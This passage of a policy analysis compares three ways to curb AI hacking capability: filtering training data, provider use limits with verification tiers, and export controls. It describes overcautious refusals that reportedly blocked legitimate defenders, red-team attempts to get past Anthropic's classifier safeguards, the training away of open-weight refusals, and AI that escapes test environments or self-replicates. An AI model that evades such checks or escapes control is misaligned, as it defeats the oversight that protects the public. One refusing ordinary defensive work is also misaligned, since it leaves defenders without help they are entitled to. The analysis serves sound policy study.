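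For open-weight developers, the most important argument for removing the skill is that the removal carries over to every copy of the weights. Once the weights have spread, the developer can do little to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express points out. Moonshot said that with Kimi K3.1 Pro it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

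Moonshot can keep this promise and still give attackers more capability than they had before, because the absolute frontier includes hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose providers restrict hacking requests. Attackers whom those providers turn away have to use models that anyone can run, and among those K3.1 Pro may be a big step up. Even after filtering, it solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as the older K3.

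It is also unclear how long the removal would last. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood long retraining on hazardous papers, but they had not been trained on the filtered material at any stage. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, and nobody seems to have published a test of how much further training would restore K3.1 Pro's lost skill. A novice could not retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but if a capable group did it once and published the result, novices could download that version.

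### What weakens the case

The first objection is that tools restore most of the lost ability. This objection is most convincing for poorly maintained networks with old flaws and reused passwords. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published by NIST, K3 produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models managed 20 on average. Yet K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Nobody had deliberately removed skills from K3, and one success is weak evidence. Still, a model that can't write a modern browser exploit can sometimes take over a small, undefended network, and a stronger model with only its exploit writing removed would presumably do so more often.

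General progress in coding is a more serious problem, because it probably made both K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 much better at exploitation than their predecessors. Moonshot's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay from filtering. Without filtering, the score on Moonshot's in-house test would have risen 57 points in the roughly three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points. At a steady pace, that is about two weeks of progress. Measured in odds, which account for the last few points being harder to gain, it is closer to four weeks. The test probably has only 21 tasks, so the true delay could be several times longer or close to zero.

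A delay of a few weeks is useful because defenders can install patches in that time, but it is a poor result if the filtering also made the model less useful for security work. The estimate is for filtering applied late, to a model that had already learned a good deal. Filtering from the start of training might produce a longer delay, but no developer has published a comparable figure for that.

Attackers can also pick another model. Moonshot has published the weights of its older K3 too, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so it can't withdraw that model. That does little harm to defenders, because K3 is much weaker than the filtered K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matters more. It scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so Moonshot's filtering lowers the score of the best model available to an attacker by about 5 points, not 9.5. Unlike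 most of the other objections, this one hardly depends on the attacker's skill, since downloading a different model is no harder than downloading K3.1 Pro. The objection would be much weaker if every open-weight developer filtered, but a single company can't make that happen.

The last objection is that defenders lose ability too. In the 2024 tests, unlearning lowered Yi-34B's score on ordinary computer security by 38 points. The effect of Moonshot's filtering on defenders is unknown. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

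Removing exploitation skill probably hurts some defenders more than others. Programmers who want to find and fix flaws need a model that reads code well, and the removal shouldn't change that much. Penetration testers need working exploits and would lose more. Both can use the same tools as attackers, often to better effect, because they have the source code and the owner's permission. Large firms can also use a hosted model that still has the skill. Defenders who have to run a model on their own machines or can't get a provider's approval would lose the most.

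### Limits on who may use the skill

The provider of a hosted model can leave the skill in the weights and decide which requests to answer, and for whom, instead of removing it.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four classes: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use work helps both attackers and defenders. Prohibited use includes ransomware and programs that destroy data, which Anthropic says offer far more to attackers than to defenders. For ordinary users, Opus 5's safeguards block prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests.

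The blocking is separate from the model's own refusals. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model mostly on long tasks carried out by agents, because those allow the most widespread abuse.

Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, as well as write secure code, patch known flaws and help respond to a break-in. The safeguards still block it from searching compiled programs for flaws, on the reasoning that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This distinction works well for commercial software but less well for open-source programs such as FreeBSD, whose code attackers can read as easily as defenders. Anthropic evidently thinks that defenders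 gain more than attackers from allowing source code searches.

Like refusals, these limits work against finished exploits, which removal doesn't affect. The tasks on which Anthropic tested its safeguards include attacks on published flaws such as Log4Shell. An automated attacker with 400 calls per task rarely succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another firm, 10a Labs, completed none in about 16 hours. Anthropic paid for this testing and doesn't claim that the safeguards are perfect. Its September report on misuse describes intruders who got considerable help from earlier Claude models.

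Users whose work the safeguards interrupt can apply for an exemption. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and had also tried to reduce that model's hacking skill during training. A company can thus combine safeguards and skill reduction in one model. Opus 5 had a single level of access, which covered work such as vulnerability research, and companies could apply separately to do penetration testing.

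Since 6 October 2026, for newer models starting with Opus 5.5, there have been three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

- Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as professional certifications or a credit for a published vulnerability, and at most 75 people in each may use it.
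- Specialized Access covers authorised tests of systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and the limit is 25 people.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain off limits at every level. Anthropic also normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. An October version of the page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, lists reasons Anthropic may turn an organisation down, including doubts about its identity, the legal environment it operates in, and customers in the military, intelligence or police. Some real defenders will fail these checks because of where they are or whom they serve.

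OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further on security tasks and to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

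| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General users | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The jump from 2.0% to 95.0% reflects a difference in willingness rather than skill, because OpenAI defines the rate as how often a model will respond to such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol has plenty of skill, and OpenAI reports elsewhere that it completed the 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* states that the specialised model won every test, but OpenAI's post contradicts this.

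The first two rows differ by only half a point. Blue access switches off the outer filters, and the model still declines 98% of the requests, so its trained refusals are enough to block nearly all of them. OpenAI chose the requests, presumably ones that Sol tends to refuse, so the rates are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary security work.

These limits also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July break-in, a gap he thinks Daybreak Blue closes. But when OpenAI opened its newer GPT-6 Cyber to Red customers in November, some researchers complained that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who run open-weight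 models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A provider can correct a use limit for one verified customer in days, but nobody can do that for a skill that isn't in the weights.

None of this restricts someone who runs an open-weight model and has trained away its refusals. Even that training seems unnecessary for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from using it to develop exploits and attack a network.

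### Limits on the tools

Governments have tried to control hacking tools, mostly through export rules. The best-known attempt is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined roughly as software that evades or defeats a computer's protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. The main concern was the sale of spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

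When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in May 2015, security researchers objected to the part about technical knowledge, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as controlled technology. A researcher might then need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The department shelved the proposal, and the United States went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and narrowed the software controls. American rules on this basis took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

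The revision of the Wassenaar export controls removed much of the harm they did to defenders. It did not make the controls any more relevant to an agent with an exploit library, because they exempt software in the public domain. The exemption covers the free version of Metasploit and most of the scanners, fuzzers and debuggers that agents use.

China's proposal of October 2026 is aimed at AI itself. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that adds 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Fourteen of the 40 are outright bans, and the other 26 require a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Two entries concern hacking:

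- The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself.
- It would require a licence to export AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities in code.

This summary follows Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, which adds that technical benchmarks determine whether a system falls under each entry. The ministry justifies the rules by citing the risk that criminals or other non-state groups could use such systems against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

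China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. They also exclude access through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). A foreign attacker could therefore keep using a hosted Chinese model, or one whose weights are already online. The draft would mainly affect the transfer of unpublished systems, which matter more to well-funded buyers than to beginners.

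The draft might do more by changing what Chinese developers publish. If a model's success rate at writing malicious code decides whether its export is banned, a company that wants to release weights has a legal reason to filter its training data. In the short run, the rules could have the opposite effect. A separate entry would require a licence for the core technology of models with at least two trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the week after the draft appeared and published the weights in early November, while the consultation was still open.

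The proposal was a draft, so it did not yet impose licences or bans, but the ministry required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately. The consultation ran until 15 November 2026, and the government was to announce a final version afterwards, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

### The three measures side by side

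The value of each measure depends on whether the attacker needs the provider's permission to use the model, and on how much the attacker can do without it. In the table, "tested" means a published measurement bears directly on the cell, "partly tested" means the measurement comes from another field or covers only part of the question, and "inferred" means the entry rests on reasoning.

| Measure | Model | Novice attacker | Expert attacker |
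|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the skill | Hosted | Inferred: blocks new exploits, but not finished ones from a library | Inferred: costs some time, since the expert can supply the missing steps |
| Removing the skill | Open-weight | Partly tested: a small drop for one model with tools, too uncertain to rely on | Partly tested: strict filtering withstood long retraining in biology, but nobody has shown this for hacking |
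| Limiting use | Hosted | Tested: blocks most harmful requests, including those that use published exploits | Partly tested: outside testers rarely got through in limited time, but real intruders have misused earlier models |
| Limiting use | Open-weight | Tested on Kimi K3: its safeguards did not stop attacks | Tested on Kimi K3, and an expert can also train refusals away |
| Limiting tools | Hosted | Inferred: little effect, because the main tools are public | Inferred: little effect, because an expert can build tools |
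| Limiting tools | Open-weight | Inferred: little effect, for the same reason | Inferred: may hinder the purchase of unpublished systems from abroad |
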